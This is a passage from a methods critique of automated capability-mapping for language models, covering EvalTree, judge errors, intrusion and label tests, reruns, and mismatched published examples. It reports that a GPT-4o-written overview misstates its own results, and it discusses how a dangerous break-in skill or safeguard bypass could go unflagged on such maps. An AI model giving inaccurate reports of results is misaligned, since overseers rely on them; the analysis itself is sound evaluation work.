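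Children with fewer than 20 questions can't prevent their parent from being extracted, so a parent could appear as a weakness even if the model solved all 19 questions in one of its children. Very small nodes are also hard to judge. In a node with five questions, three failures are significant at a threshold of 88%, but even five failures aren't at 40%, because a model with a true accuracy of 40% would fail all five 7.8% of the time.

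Zeng and colleagues do not correct for multiple tests. They suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold, since a lower one makes acceptable skills less likely to be flagged by mistake. That is workable for exploration, but the user still doesn't know what share of the extracted weaknesses to expect to be false. If 100 nodes had a true accuracy exactly at the threshold, up to five could fail the first test by chance, although the condition on children would remove some of them.

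### Results on held-out questions and costs

To compare EvalTree with two other methods, Zeng and colleagues split MATH into 4,000 questions for finding weaknesses and 1,000 for checking them. They split 10,000 real user requests from the WildChat collection in the same way, into 8,000 and 2,000.

TextDiff gives GPT-4o 50 failed and 50 solved questions and asks for 20 possible weaknesses. It then finds the questions that test each weakness and keeps the weaknesses with the lowest accuracy on those questions. QualEval has a model derive 20 capabilities from the whole benchmark, scores every question for its relevance to each capability, and assigns each question to two of them. The capabilities on which the evaluated model performs worst become the weakness profile.

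For each description, GPT-4o mini picked out the held-out questions that required the skill, and Zeng and colleagues measured the tested model's performance on them. Scores should be low if the profile describes real weaknesses. The questions matched to EvalTree's profiles had the lowest scores throughout, both for two small models on MATH and in a comparison of two others on WildChat.

TextDiff had an advantage in this test because it matched questions to skills with the same procedure as the assessment. However, the published curves show each method's best result over all its thresholds, and EvalTree may produce more distinct profiles than the other two methods, which would give it more chances of a low score.

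Scores for single weaknesses are also noisy. Accuracy on one weakness TextDiff found, trigonometric equations, was 11.11%, which could be one correct answer out of nine, and the 95% interval would then be about 2% to 44%. Averages over many weaknesses are more convincing, and EvalTree also did better when Zeng and colleagues planted known weaknesses.

A training experiment suggests that the extracted weaknesses are useful in practice. With a threshold of 40%, EvalTree found nine weaknesses in Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. Zeng and colleagues trained the model on 128 generated problems aimed at these weaknesses, and its accuracy on the held-out questions rose from 48.7% to 52.4%. This gain was 2.5 times as large as the gain from training on 128 general mathematics problems.

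To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff's model calls also cost about 20 times as much as EvalTree's, and QualEval's cost about eight times as much. EvalTree needs one call to describe each question and one to describe each group, however many weaknesses the user wants, while TextDiff has to check every question against every proposed weakness. For the 1,330 tasks of the GPT-4o run and 20 proposed weaknesses, TextDiff would need 26,600 checks and EvalTree fewer than 2,660 calls.

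### Finding the cause of a low score

A significant result makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the subject lacks the skill named in the label. In the Chatbot Arena node, for example, voters favoured models that complied with toxic requests. Zeng and colleagues measured this effect with an automatic moderation tool.

| Measure | Whole benchmark | This node |
|---|---|---|
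| Requests flagged as toxic | 4.72% | 19.50% |
| Voters preferred the toxic answer to the non-toxic one | 50.89% | 86.84% |
| Voters preferred the toxic answer or called a tie | 71.98% | 97.37% |

The last two rows cover only pairs in which the tool flagged exactly one answer. Training GPT-4 to win more of these votes could have made it less safe.

The node's percentages match 33 and 37 out of 38 pairs, so the sample may be that small. Even with only 38 pairs, the 95% interval for the preference rate would be about 73% to 94%, well above the 50.89% for the whole benchmark. The tool tends to miss toxic text, so the true share of toxic requests is probably higher than 19.50%.

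In a discovery archive, the scoring program or the judge model takes the place of the voters. The quickest way to check the scoring is to read the failed answers in each weak group before reporting it. GPT-4o's mathematics group has only 14 failed tasks, which one person could read in an afternoon. Lu and colleagues give two examples of correct mathematical answers that the automatic scoring marked as failures, one on the volume of a truncated cone and one on a quadratic equation. If both tasks belong to this group, correcting them would raise its success rate from 54.8% to 61.3%, which is still far too low to be explained by chance.

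## Checking the map with people and with repeated runs

Reading 14 failed answers can settle whether the mathematics row is sound, but a map with 25 rows needs broader checks. It also needs several kinds of checks, because it can be wrong in four ways.

| Question | Effect on the map if the answer is no | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Are the tasks valid? | A low rate may come from broken or ambiguous tasks | People read the instructions, answers and scoring rules |
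| Do the groups hang together? | A rate averages over unrelated tasks | Intrusion tests |
| Do the labels fit? | Readers connect a rate with the wrong ability | Label-matching tests |
| Would the map come out the same again? | A finding may be an accident of one run | Repeated runs |

These checks are separate because a group can be meaningless even when every task in it is valid, and ten runs can all produce the same map with the same bad label.

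### The human survey of tasks and scores

Lu and colleagues used CloudResearch, a platform for online studies, to recruit crowd workers who had used language models. Workers read a task's description, its stated capability and the instruction. They said whether the instruction made sense and fitted the description and capability, and estimated the difficulty on a five-point scale. They then saw GPT-4o's answer and judged whether it succeeded, with the option to answer "unsure".

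They considered 92.2% of the tasks valid, which is good evidence that GPT-4o usually wrote coherent tasks. But at the same rate, about 100 tasks across the archive would be invalid, and GPT-4o failed only 143 in total. Broken tasks are probably harder to pass than sound ones. If GPT-4o failed half of the broken tasks, they would account for about a third of all the failures on the map.

"Valid" also has a narrow meaning here, because the survey script shows the instruction but not the scoring program. The "Hello World" task would probably be judged valid, even though its scoring rule rejects a subject that copies the quotation marks.

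Survey workers received 25 cents per task and earned $15.79 an hour on average, so they spent about 57 seconds on each task. That is enough time to judge a recipe but not a contract or a proof. The total bill of $329.25, including fees, would pay for at most 1,317 ratings. The archive has 1,330 tasks, so the survey could not have covered them all, and each extra rating of the same task left another task unrated.

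To compare the automatic scores with the workers' judgements, Lu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines two proportions:

- Precision (P) is the share of automatic passes that the raters also accepted.
- Recall (R) is the share of answers accepted by the raters that also passed automatically.

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Whether an F1 score of 0.86 is good depends on how common success is. The following counts are invented, but they have the same F1 score and 89% automatic pass rate as the GPT-4o run.

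| | Raters saw a success | Raters saw a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pass | 72 | 17 |
| Automatic failure | 6 | 5 |

Precision is 72/89, recall is 72/78 and F1 is 0.86, but a judge that passed every answer would have an F1 of 0.88. The raters would overturn more than half of the automatic failures, which are the results a developer most wants to trust. The raters and the automatic judge agree on 77% of the answers, but chance would produce 72% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.18.

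The result may be much better than this. Lu and colleagues describe their F1 graphs as "class-balanced". If that means the score gives failures the same weight as passes, a judge that passed everything would get less than 0.5. They also publish the full table of agreements and disagreements, which is more informative than F1.

That table has more false passes than false failures, so the automatic scoring was slightly generous. Agreement was reasonable for tasks the workers rated from very easy to difficult, and weaker for very difficult ones. The automatic success rate hardly changed with difficulty, while the workers' rate fell steeply. Either the judge accepted many wrong answers to hard tasks or the workers rejected correct answers they could not follow in a minute. Experts would have to rate a sample of the hardest tasks to tell which.

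The survey covered tasks and scores. The workers saw no groups or labels, so the 92.2% does not measure whether the 25 rows make sense.

An auditor with a small budget should start with the 143 failed tasks. Three ratings for each would cost about $107 before fees and would show how many failed because of a fault in the task or the scoring.

### What judge errors do to success rates

Suppose a group's true success rate is t. The scoring wrongly fails a share m of the correct answers and wrongly passes a share f of the wrong ones. The map then shows

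observed rate = (1 − m) × t + f × (1 − t)

With m = 5% and f = 40%, a group with a true rate of 90% appears at 89.5%, and one with a true rate of 60% appears at 73%. When m and f are the same for both groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − m − f, so the 30-point gap here shrinks to 16.5 points.

Error rates that differ between groups can also create gaps. Suppose two groups have a true rate of 80% and m is 5% for both. If code scores one group and never accepts a wrong answer, that group's measured rate is 76%. If a lenient judge model with f = 40% scores the other, its measured rate is 84%. All four rows with perfect scores in the GPT-4o map (dialogue, legal texts, metaphors and recipes) consist largely of open-ended tasks that code can rarely score, so this effect may partly explain their scores.

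If human ratings provide estimates of m and f, a map-maker can reverse the formula:

t = (observed rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

The estimates should come from the group in question, because an average over the whole archive would hide the difference between easy and very difficult tasks.

### Intrusion tests for groups

Topic-model researchers have long had to check whether automatic groups mean anything to people. A topic model sorts documents by finding words that tend to occur together, and each topic is essentially a list of words. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) proposed a test called word intrusion. A person sees five of a topic's most probable words and one word that doesn't belong, in random order, and has to pick out the intruder.

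Nearly everyone would pick "senator" as the intruder in the list "flour, oven, butter, senator, dough, sugar". If people can't agree on the intruder, the topic probably has no clear theme. The intruder must be common in another topic, or people could spot it by its rarity alone.

In their results, models that were better at predicting unseen text did not always have topics that were easier to understand, and sometimes had topics that were harder to understand. This is a reason not to rely on automatic measures. The silhouette score used to choose groups raises the same doubt, because only people can judge whether distances between embeddings correspond to a theme.

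The same test is easy to apply to a discovery archive. A rater reads several tasks from one group and one from another, and picks the intruder, the task that doesn't belong. A recipe among logic puzzles is obvious, so a group could pass against random intruders and still overlap heavily with its neighbour. Drawing the intruder from the nearest group makes the test stricter. If raters can't tell the two puzzle rows of the GPT-4o map apart on this stricter test, the map-maker should merge them.

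However, an intrusion test can show that a group of tasks has a common theme, but not that it measures one ability. Thirty recipe tasks could pass because they look alike on the surface, even if some test arithmetic with quantities and others test knowledge of allergies.

### Matching tests for labels

Chang and colleagues also tested whether topics fitted the documents assigned to them. They showed people a document's title and opening alongside four topics, three that were prominent in the document according to the model and one that was not, and again asked them to pick the intruder. The equivalent for a capability map is to show a rater one task and several labels and ask which label fits best.

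In *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025), annotators read some of the documents in a group, work out a category for themselves, and then judge whether other documents belong to it. This is close to how someone uses a map in practice. It also distinguishes a bad label from a bad group, which a matching test can confuse. If annotators can write a category that works, the group is sound and only the published label needs replacing. If they can't, the group itself is flawed and a new label won't fix it.

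They also tried language models in place of the annotators and found that the best ones were statistically indistinguishable from a single human annotator, so it is reasonable to use a model for a large part of such a study. For a discovery archive, that model should come from a different developer than the scientist and the labelling model, because models with similar training may misread a task in the same way.

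### A small study of the GPT-4o map

A study of the 25 rows could have two parts.

| | Intrusion test | Label test |
|---|---|---|
| What a rater sees | Five tasks: four from one group and one from the nearest other group | One task and four labels: its own and the three most similar |
| Items | 12 per group, 300 in total | 6 per group, 150 in total |
| Raters per item | 1 | 3 |
| Judgements | 300 | 450 |
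| Correct by chance | 20% | 25% |

At 50 cents per judgement, twice what Lu and colleagues paid, the study would cost $375 before fees. Raters should see the task's instruction rather than the scientist's description, because the label is based on that description and could repeat its errors. They should not see whether GPT-4o succeeded.

In the intrusion test, a group could pass if raters find the intruder in at least six of the 12 items. A rater who only guessed would do this about 2% of the time. If raters' true success rate is 70%, the group will pass in about 96% of studies. Using a new set of tasks for each item keeps one unusually easy set from deciding the result.

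The label test measures accuracy, the share of choices that match the map. With 150 tasks and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% interval would extend about seven percentage points either way. Six tasks per group are enough only to flag labels that fail badly.

The other figure is the agreement between raters, measured by kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters choose the same label for 70% of tasks and would agree on 25% by chance, kappa is 0.45/0.75, or 0.60. Looking at raw agreement and kappa together can help identify what to repair.

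| Raters agree with each other | Raters agree with the map | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | The task is in the wrong group, or the label misdescribes the group |
| No | No | The labels are vague or overlap |

### Models in place of human raters

Saban ran a label test of this kind with a model as the rater. GPT-5.4 had written the labels for the FailureScope groups, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano relabelled an earlier version with 15 groups, using the same prompt and examples. The two models assigned the same type of failure to 11 of the 15 groups (73%), but kappa was only 0.25, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement. In all four disagreements, one model labelled the group a reasoning failure and the other labelled it a knowledge gap.

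GPT-5.4-nano also received ten tasks from each group and judged whether they matched the original label. It accepted only 82 of 150 (54.7%), with rates of 93.3% for arithmetic groups and 30% for the parts of one very large group. Saban argues that the groups remain useful for predicting failures even if their labels are inaccurate. That may be true for software that selects test questions, but someone reading the map has only the labels to rely on. If GPT-5.4-nano judged the tasks correctly, this map's labels would have misled a reader about nearly half of them.

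Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report much better figures for their 17 categories of error. The first is coverage, the share of errors that fit one of the categories, which was 95.2% of 7,049 wrong answers. Only one error ended up under "other", and 48 were too hard to analyse. Most of the remaining uncovered errors belonged to rare or uninformative categories that they had left out of the final list. High coverage is easy to achieve with broad categories, though, since a single category called "mistake" would cover every error.

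The second figure, 92% accuracy, is how often another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, picked an error's assigned category over a random other one as the better fit. Guessing would give 50%.

This test is easy because a random alternative is usually clearly wrong. The answer about cubes that gave only one of the three solutions belongs under "Missing Required Element". The judge could reject "Unit Conversion Error" or "Tool/API Usage Error" at once, but would have to think about "Incomplete Reasoning" or "Answer Selection Error".

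Suppose every category has two close rivals among the other 16. A random alternative is then a close rival only one time in eight. A judge that always rejected absurd alternatives and tossed a coin between close ones would score

7/8 + 1/8 × 1/2 = 94%.

So the 92% accuracy doesn't show that people can tell similar categories apart. A harder test would offer the most similar category as the alternative, or all 17 categories at once. There is some evidence that accuracy would stay high. The same method built a taxonomy for MMLU-Pro alone with only five categories, which left fewer obviously wrong alternatives, and accuracy was still 91%.

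MMLU-Pro also allows a comparison with human work, because its creators had sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand.

| Category in the manual analysis | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | 39% |
| Lack of specific knowledge | 35% |
| Calculation errors | 12% |
| Question understanding errors | 4% |
| Other | 10% |

The automatic categories were logical reasoning errors, factual errors, mathematical mistakes, prompt misinterpretation and incomplete answers. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar distribution in the manual categories, except that two automatic categories corresponded to one manual category and only the manual set had an "other". This is encouraging because the model produced nearly the same list as people did.

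But the two methods can produce similar totals and still disagree about individual errors. If each method puts 40 of 100 errors under reasoning, they could have all 40 in common or none. If both sorted at random in these proportions, they would share about 16. Comparing the methods error by error and reporting kappa would show whether they agree more than chance would predict.

### Tests with known answers

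Human raters can judge whether a map looks sensible, but not whether it has missed something. A map-maker can test for omissions by planting weaknesses and checking whether the method recovers them.

Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree, TextDiff and QualEval in this way, with their ten simulated weaknesses in mathematics and ten more for the WildChat requests. The mathematical ones included geometric probability, factoring quadratic inequalities, and finding common factors. The simulated model's chance of solving a question was

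0.7 × dᵐ

where m is the number of planted weaknesses that the question involves and d sets how severe they are.

| Planted weaknesses in the question | d = 0.2 | d = 0.4 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One | 14% | 28% | 35% |
| Two | 3% | 11% | 18% |

Each method received the invented results and returned a list of weaknesses. Precision measures how many of the questions under a reported weakness belong to any planted one, averaged over the reported weaknesses. Recall measures how many of the questions under a planted weakness belong to any reported one, averaged in the same way. For MATH with d = 0.2 and ten reported weaknesses, the results were:

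| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

QualEval missed almost nothing because its descriptions were so broad. One of them, "Employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies", could apply to most of the benchmark. EvalTree missed about a fifth of the affected questions but was far more specific. It also had the best F1 scores for most list lengths in the other settings, and the pattern held when Zeng and colleagues computed the scores on separate questions.

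This is stronger evidence than the comparison on held-out questions, because it also counts the weaknesses a method misses. In some ways it still makes all three methods look better than they are. GPT-4o mini assigned questions to both the planted and the reported weaknesses, so its mistakes could partly cancel out. The invented results also contained no scoring errors.

The planted weaknesses were severe, too. Even at d = 0.5, one weakness halves the chance of success. GPT-4o's success rate in advanced mathematics is 61% of its overall rate, and its success rate on puzzles is 79% of it. A method that finds the planted weaknesses could still miss real ones as mild as these.

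The same test would work on a discovery archive. The map-maker keeps the tasks, replaces the recorded outcomes with invented ones, and rebuilds the map. A run with no planted weaknesses is just as useful. If every task has an 89% chance of success, any weakness on the new map is false. This run would also measure the distortion from including the outcome in the embedded text, because if the groups' success rates differ by more than chance allows, the grouping must have produced the differences.

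Clio's test with synthetic conversations also had known answers, and Tamkin and colleagues found that its 94% accuracy held up well across several languages. However, the score measures only whether a conversation is placed in the right broad category. Clio could have merged two narrow topics within one category without lowering its score, so the test is weaker evidence for the lower levels, where a developer would look for specific failures.

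### Running the discovery again

Lu and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o run with three random seeds, the starting values for a program's random choices. They stopped each run after 500 proposals to save money. They then plotted all the tasks together with t-SNE, using a different colour for each run, and found that the colours covered roughly the same regions. They conclude that the method produces a stable "capability signature" for a given scientist and subject.

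The plot supports the more modest claim that GPT-4o tends to invent tasks on the same subjects each time. At the full run's average acceptance rate, about 133 of a short run's 500 proposals would be accepted. A group needs at least 16 tasks, so each short run could fill at most eight groups. Even a somewhat higher acceptance rate early on would not bring that number near 25, so the comparison can't show whether the 25 rows would recur. It was also made by eye, on a kind of plot that can hide differences, and it doesn't show how often GPT-4o solved the tasks.

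Changing the scientist has a much larger effect, but it barely changes GPT-4o's overall success rate, which is 89.8% over the 46 rows of Claude Sonnet 3.5's map and 89.2% over the 25 rows of its own map.

The two maps show different weaknesses, though. GPT-4o's map has a mathematics row at 54.8%. The lowest row on Claude Sonnet 3.5's map is the design of quantum-era cryptographic systems at 75.0% (21 of 28 tasks), and a row that low can easily appear by chance even when all the groups are equally strong. That map has no row for ordinary mathematical problems. Claude Sonnet 3.5 may have written some, since its tasks covered most of the regions that GPT-4o's did, but they would be spread over rows with other names. Someone with only this map would not learn about GPT-4o's clearest weakness.

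Changing the subject seems to affect the list of rows less. When GPT-4o explored Llama3-8B, the map again had rows for recipes, humour, poetry, legal documents and metaphors, and one label, "Code generation, debugging, and algorithm design tasks", was identical. The success rates did change, with puzzles falling from 70.2% to 28.0%. So the list, which can fairly be called a "signature", mostly reflects the tasks the scientist tends to generate, while the success rates depend more on the subject.

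Two scientist models can produce different maps without either being wrong, because they may write different tasks. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists to widen coverage. A weakness that appears with more than one of them is also less likely to come from how one model writes tasks.

### Measuring agreement between two groupings

The adjusted Rand index, which the study of literature maps used, replaces comparison by eye with a numerical measure of how closely two groupings agree. It counts the pairs of tasks that both groupings put together or both separate, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Group names don't affect the score.

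Suppose two runs of a grouping method divide the same six tasks like this:

| | Groups |
|---|---|
| First run | {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} |
| Second run | {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} |

Six tasks form 15 pairs. The first run puts six pairs together, and the second puts seven together. Four pairs are together in both runs: 1–2, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6. The number expected by chance is 6 × 7 ÷ 15 = 2.8. The index uses the average of six and seven, 6.5, as the highest possible value.

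adjusted Rand index = (4 − 2.8) ÷ (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

Only task 3 has moved, but with so few tasks, one move affects many pairs. The runs agree on ten of the 15 pairs, so without the correction for chance the score would be 67%, which overstates their similarity.

The index requires both groupings to contain the same tasks, but two discovery runs produce different tasks. A map-maker can solve this by pooling the tasks from both runs and assigning each task to one group from each run, for example the group with the nearest centre.

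### What the published reruns show

Saban reports an adjusted Rand index of 0.99 for FailureScope, averaged over 50 random resamples of the 1,253 hard tasks. This nearly perfect agreement shows that the final grouping doesn't depend on a few particular tasks. But the embedding stayed fixed throughout, so the resampling doesn't measure variation from the steps before grouping, including the choice of models.

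A fuller rerun gave 23 groups instead of 25 and a silhouette score of 0.140 instead of 0.119. Saban attributes the difference to the grouping algorithm's sensitivity to its random seed. But every random step is supposed to use the same seed, so a change in software or settings may be responsible. A difference of two groups would hardly matter if the main findings were the same. An adjusted Rand index between the two versions would show how many tasks moved.

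Saban also varied the minimum group size from 5 to 30, and the number of first-stage groups stayed between seven and ten. This looks stable, but it is hard to reconcile with the 25 groups in the final map. The table lists nine groups at the chosen minimum of 10, and splitting the one very large group in two would make only ten, so the table probably describes a different version.

The shuffling test for FailureScope has a more basic problem. Saban kept the group assignments from the rerun and shuffled each model's passes and failures among the tasks. This preserves each model's success rate but removes any tendency for models to fail the same tasks. Over 1,000 shuffles, the silhouette score averaged −0.085 and never reached the unshuffled score of 0.140.

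However, the algorithm had fitted the groups to the real data and was not rerun on the shuffled data. Even data without any groups would pass such a test. For example, if many points spread evenly between 0 and 1 are split at 0.5, the two halves have a silhouette score of about 0.63, although the split is arbitrary. Shuffling the points between the halves lowers the score to around zero every time. A fair test would regroup each shuffled dataset and compare the best scores. Saban thought 1,000 fresh runs would take too much computation, but even 50 would have been more informative.

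For their 17 categories of error, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built the taxonomy twice more under different conditions and matched the categories by hand.

| | Original | Larger rerun | Smaller rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b | qwen-30b-thinking |
| Share of failures sampled | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Prompt | Original | Reworded | Not reported as changed |
| New categories with a match in the original (precision) | – | 88% | 100% |
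| Original categories found again (recall) | – | 88% | 52% |

The larger rerun recovered 15 of the 17 original categories, and the two it missed were the rarest. This is the best published evidence that model-written categories can recur, but some of the matches are loose. The researchers paired "Naming/Symbol Error" with "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error", "Unit Conversion Error" with "Incorrect Data Handling", and counting errors with "Statistical or Probability Miscalculation". Without these three pairs, recall would fall from 88% to 71%.

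The smaller rerun found eight of the ten most common categories but only nine of the 17 overall, and it had no category for factual errors. Both the model and the sample size changed, so the comparison can't show which change caused the difference. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suspect that the sample was too small to represent the less common errors. The full GPT-4o discovery run has 143 failed tasks, far fewer than the roughly 3,500 errors in that smaller sample, so a taxonomy of its errors would probably be even less stable.

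## What is lost between the tasks and the report

A map can pass all these checks and still mislead, because condensing an archive discards most of the evidence. The table follows the GPT-4o run from its proposals to the opening pages of its report.

| Stage | What remains | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 5,000 task families | Ideas that GPT-4o never had or that did not fit the format |
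| Archive | 1,330 tasks | 3,670 proposals |
| Verdicts | 1,330 passes and failures | Differences among some 13,300 attempts |
| Map | 25 rows | Differences between tasks in the same row |
| Examples | At most 127 tasks | At least 1,203 tasks |
| Overview | Three surprising capabilities and three surprising failures | Most of the rows, including puzzles |

Six examples per group would allow 150 examples in total, but many groups had fewer than three failures to choose from. The examples can include at most 52 of the 143 failures, based on a row-by-row count. In the puzzle group, at least 28 of the 31 failures are left out.

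### Losses before the grouping

Lu and colleagues used only text tasks with one request and one reply, so the run could not test some abilities. Their settings also cap each response at 1,000 tokens, about 750 words. If the cap applied to GPT-4o's written reasoning when it was the model being tested, some failures on long puzzles may be answers that ran out of space. The row for advanced mathematics lists a 54.8% success rate but not the cap.

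The novelty filter probably accounts for most of the 3,670 missing proposals, but not necessarily all. The scientist also had to mark a task as finished before the software would save it, and it was instructed not to do so on the final step if the task still had major problems. Losing near-duplicates has little effect on the map, but losing unfinished tasks may have more, because the abilities hardest to score automatically are also the most likely to produce them. An auditor should look for both kinds in the public logs.

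The verdicts lose information too. If a scoring program crashes, the software records a zero, so a bug counts as a failure by the subject. The prompt for inventing tasks includes a reminder to the scientist that an earlier failure may mean the task was faulty, but the prompts for writing the report do not.

In their abstract, Lu and colleagues describe "high agreement" between automatic and human scoring, and they support this with the F1 score of 0.86. Their full breakdown is less reassuring:

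| | Raters saw a success | Raters saw a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pass | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| Automatic failure | 6.4% | 4.5% |

These percentages give an ordinary F1 score of 0.86, so the published score does not give failures the same weight as successes. Cohen's kappa is only about 0.16. The raters accepted 59% of the answers that the automatic scoring had failed, and they put the overall success rate at about 79% rather than 89%. They had only about a minute per task and must have made mistakes, so 79% isn't the true rate either. But the abstract does not reveal that the raters disputed most of the recorded failures.

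### Answers that do not fit their questions

Some published examples seem to pair a question with the wrong answer. Three come from the run in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist and GPT-4o was the subject.

| GPT-4o had to | The printed answer |
|---|---|
| Build a cipher from ten colour words | Uses ten animals, and encodes the message correctly with them |
| Write a sentence in Lojban, an invented language, about staying home if it rains | Is in Ithkuil, another invented language, and is about nostalgia |
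| Design a language for the Resonants, who live in dark water and use echolocation | Describes the Chromavores, who live on a gaseous planet and use quantum states |

Lu and colleagues present the cipher as a case of GPT-4o ignoring an instruction, but the answer looks like a good response to a second problem about animals. Most likely, the software printed the instruction from one of the task family's two problems with the answer to the other. Someone would have to open the record to find out why the task failed.

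The body of the paper gives a shortened version of the Resonants answer that describes echolocation clicks and directional echoes, which suit the question. The full answer in the appendix mentions neither. The short version may come from a different attempt, but a reader who saw only that version could not notice the mismatch.

The failed arithmetic task needs the same check. It would be odd for GPT-4o, reasoning in writing, to fail most attempts at adding 5 and 3, multiplying by 2 and subtracting 4. The printed answer, 10, may be correct for the family's other problem. The archive is public, so a developer should be able to check this in a few minutes, and should do so before looking for a weakness in arithmetic.

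Full records can also cast doubt on successes. Lu and colleagues chose one of GPT-4o's answers as an example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning. The task was to describe a solid from three views. The side view is a rectangle two units high with a triangle three units high on top, which suggests a block with a pyramid on it. GPT-4o described only a pyramid three units high, yet gave the total height as five.

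### The largest row may be the leftover tasks

HDBSCAN normally leaves some points outside every group, but the 25 rows add up to exactly 1,330 tasks. The software may have treated the leftover points as another group, which GPT-4o then named like the others. This inference is based on the published tables and plots, not the grouping code.

The leftover tasks are probably in the largest row, "Creative generation, logic puzzles, and computational reasoning", which has 185 tasks. Its label combines subjects that have rows of their own. The plot in GPT-4o's report also labels 24 groups and omits only this one, although the chart of success rates in the same report includes all 25. Leftover tasks would be scattered across the plot, leaving no sensible place for a label.

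The report's contents list also omits the row. This is weaker evidence, because the list also omits the recipe group, which does have a label on the plot. The end of the list may have run off the page.

The other two runs have a similar row at the top of their tables.

| Run | Largest row | Tasks | Share of archive | Success rate | Whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o exploring itself | Creative generation, logic puzzles, and computational reasoning | 185 | 13.9% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
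| GPT-4o exploring Llama3-8B | Creative and Technical Generation Across Modalities | 145 | 10.4% | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 exploring GPT-4o | Creative interdisciplinary design and analysis across multiple domains | 382 | 13.3% | 90.8% | 89.8% |

All three labels are vague, and all three success rates are fairly close to the average for the archive, as they would be for a mixture of everything. The other two tables also leave no tasks unplaced. (The Claude Sonnet 3.5 table adds up to one task too many, but it appears to contain a misprint. One row gives a success rate of 78.0% for 42 tasks, which is impossible. With 41 tasks, both the rate and the total are right.)

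Lu and colleagues set hdbscan's "minimum samples" to 4 instead of the default, which would have been 16, the same as the minimum group size. According to hdbscan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, lowering this setting reduces the number of unplaced points only up to a limit. The run therefore probably still left some points unplaced.

The row could instead be a real but broad group, or the researchers could have moved each leftover task to its nearest group, which would also make the totals match. Neither possibility would explain the missing label on the plot. An auditor could test the inference by rerunning the grouping with the published settings, which include the random seed, and counting the tasks that hdbscan labels −1. A count close to 185 would be convincing evidence for the inference.

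If the inference is correct, the map has 24 groups, and about one task in seven belongs to none of them. These tasks include 19 failures, more than any row except puzzles. The labelling prompt did not let GPT-4o answer that the tasks had nothing in common, so it had to label them as a capability.

### Rare abilities and mixed rows

A success rate is a poor way to detect a rare, dangerous ability. Suppose 15 tasks in the archive require the subject to break into a computer system. A group needs at least 16 tasks, so these might join the row for code, where GPT-4o passed 57 of 60 tasks.

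| Tasks added to the code row | Passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 of 60 | 95.0% |
| One break-in, successful | 58 of 61 | 95.1% |
| Fifteen break-ins, all successful | 72 of 75 | 96.0% |
| Fifteen break-ins, all refused | 57 of 75 | 76.0% |

The dangerous model scores slightly higher than before, and the model that refuses appears weak at programming. No threshold for low success rates would flag the dangerous model.

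The novelty filter makes such a skill even less likely to get its own row, because it discards near-duplicates while the grouping needs at least 16 similar tasks. A narrow skill may never reach that number, however often the scientist generates tasks for it.

The skill could also be missing from the archive. If one proposal in 1,000 involved it, the run would produce about five such proposals. At the average acceptance rate of 27%, the chance that none entered the archive would be roughly one in four.

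The examples offer little protection against missing a dangerous capability, because GPT-4o chooses them using a prompt that calls for surprising results and does not mention harm. A dangerous success that an expert would expect could be left out. Lu and colleagues hope that discovery runs will find, for instance, new ways around a model's safeguards. A run might well find one, but it would barely affect the map, so someone would have to search the archive for it.

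A row can also average very different results. The puzzle row, where GPT-4o's success rate is 70.2%, covers both solving and creating puzzles. If 40 of its 104 tasks asked for a new puzzle and GPT-4o passed them all, it would have passed 33 of the 64 solving tasks, or 52%, which is lower than its success rate in advanced mathematics.

This split is invented, but the problem is familiar in evaluation. *Eureka* (2024), an analysis of 12 models, breaks scores down by subcategory and finds specific weaknesses within broader capabilities. A map-maker could do the same for the puzzle row by separating tasks scored by code from those scored by a judge model, which would roughly separate solving from creating.

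### What the size of a row means

The GPT-4o map has 72 tasks on music and 31 on advanced mathematics. These counts reflect which tasks the scientist proposed and the filter accepted, not how common or important the two subjects are.

Giving every row the same weight, regardless of its size, changes the overall rate only from 89.2% to 89.3%. But the weights matter a great deal to someone with particular needs. If half of an analyst's requests were advanced mathematics, a quarter data interpretation and a quarter code, the row rates would predict a success rate of about 71%.

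The archive can contain tasks on a subject that has no row on the map. Lu and colleagues mention cryptography and memory-based logic among the subjects of their examples, but neither appears in the name of any row on GPT-4o's map. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, cryptography has two rows, both with success rates below 80%, but a reader of GPT-4o's map would have had no reason to ask about cryptography.

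### The overview compared with the table

Some of what GPT-4o wrote in the overview conflicts with the published results.

| Statement in the overview | Published results |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o has weaknesses in basic proofs | It passed 19 of 21 proof tasks (90.5%), slightly above its overall rate |
| Strategic planning is a challenge | It passed 44 of 48 tasks in that group (91.7%) |
| It does well on structured, rule-based tasks and worse on abstract ones | Mathematics, puzzles and spatial manipulation have the lowest rates, while metaphors are at 100% |
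| Spatial reasoning is strong (origami) and limited (games) | It passed 38 of 51 spatial tasks (74.5%) |
| The subject is "GPT-4" | The subject was GPT-4o, a different model |

The overview's third statement is the most misleading, because it gives general guidance on when to trust the model, and the results in the table are nearly the opposite. GPT-4o did worst where answers are easiest to check against a rule. Lenient judging of open-ended answers may partly explain this, but the results still don't support the guidance.

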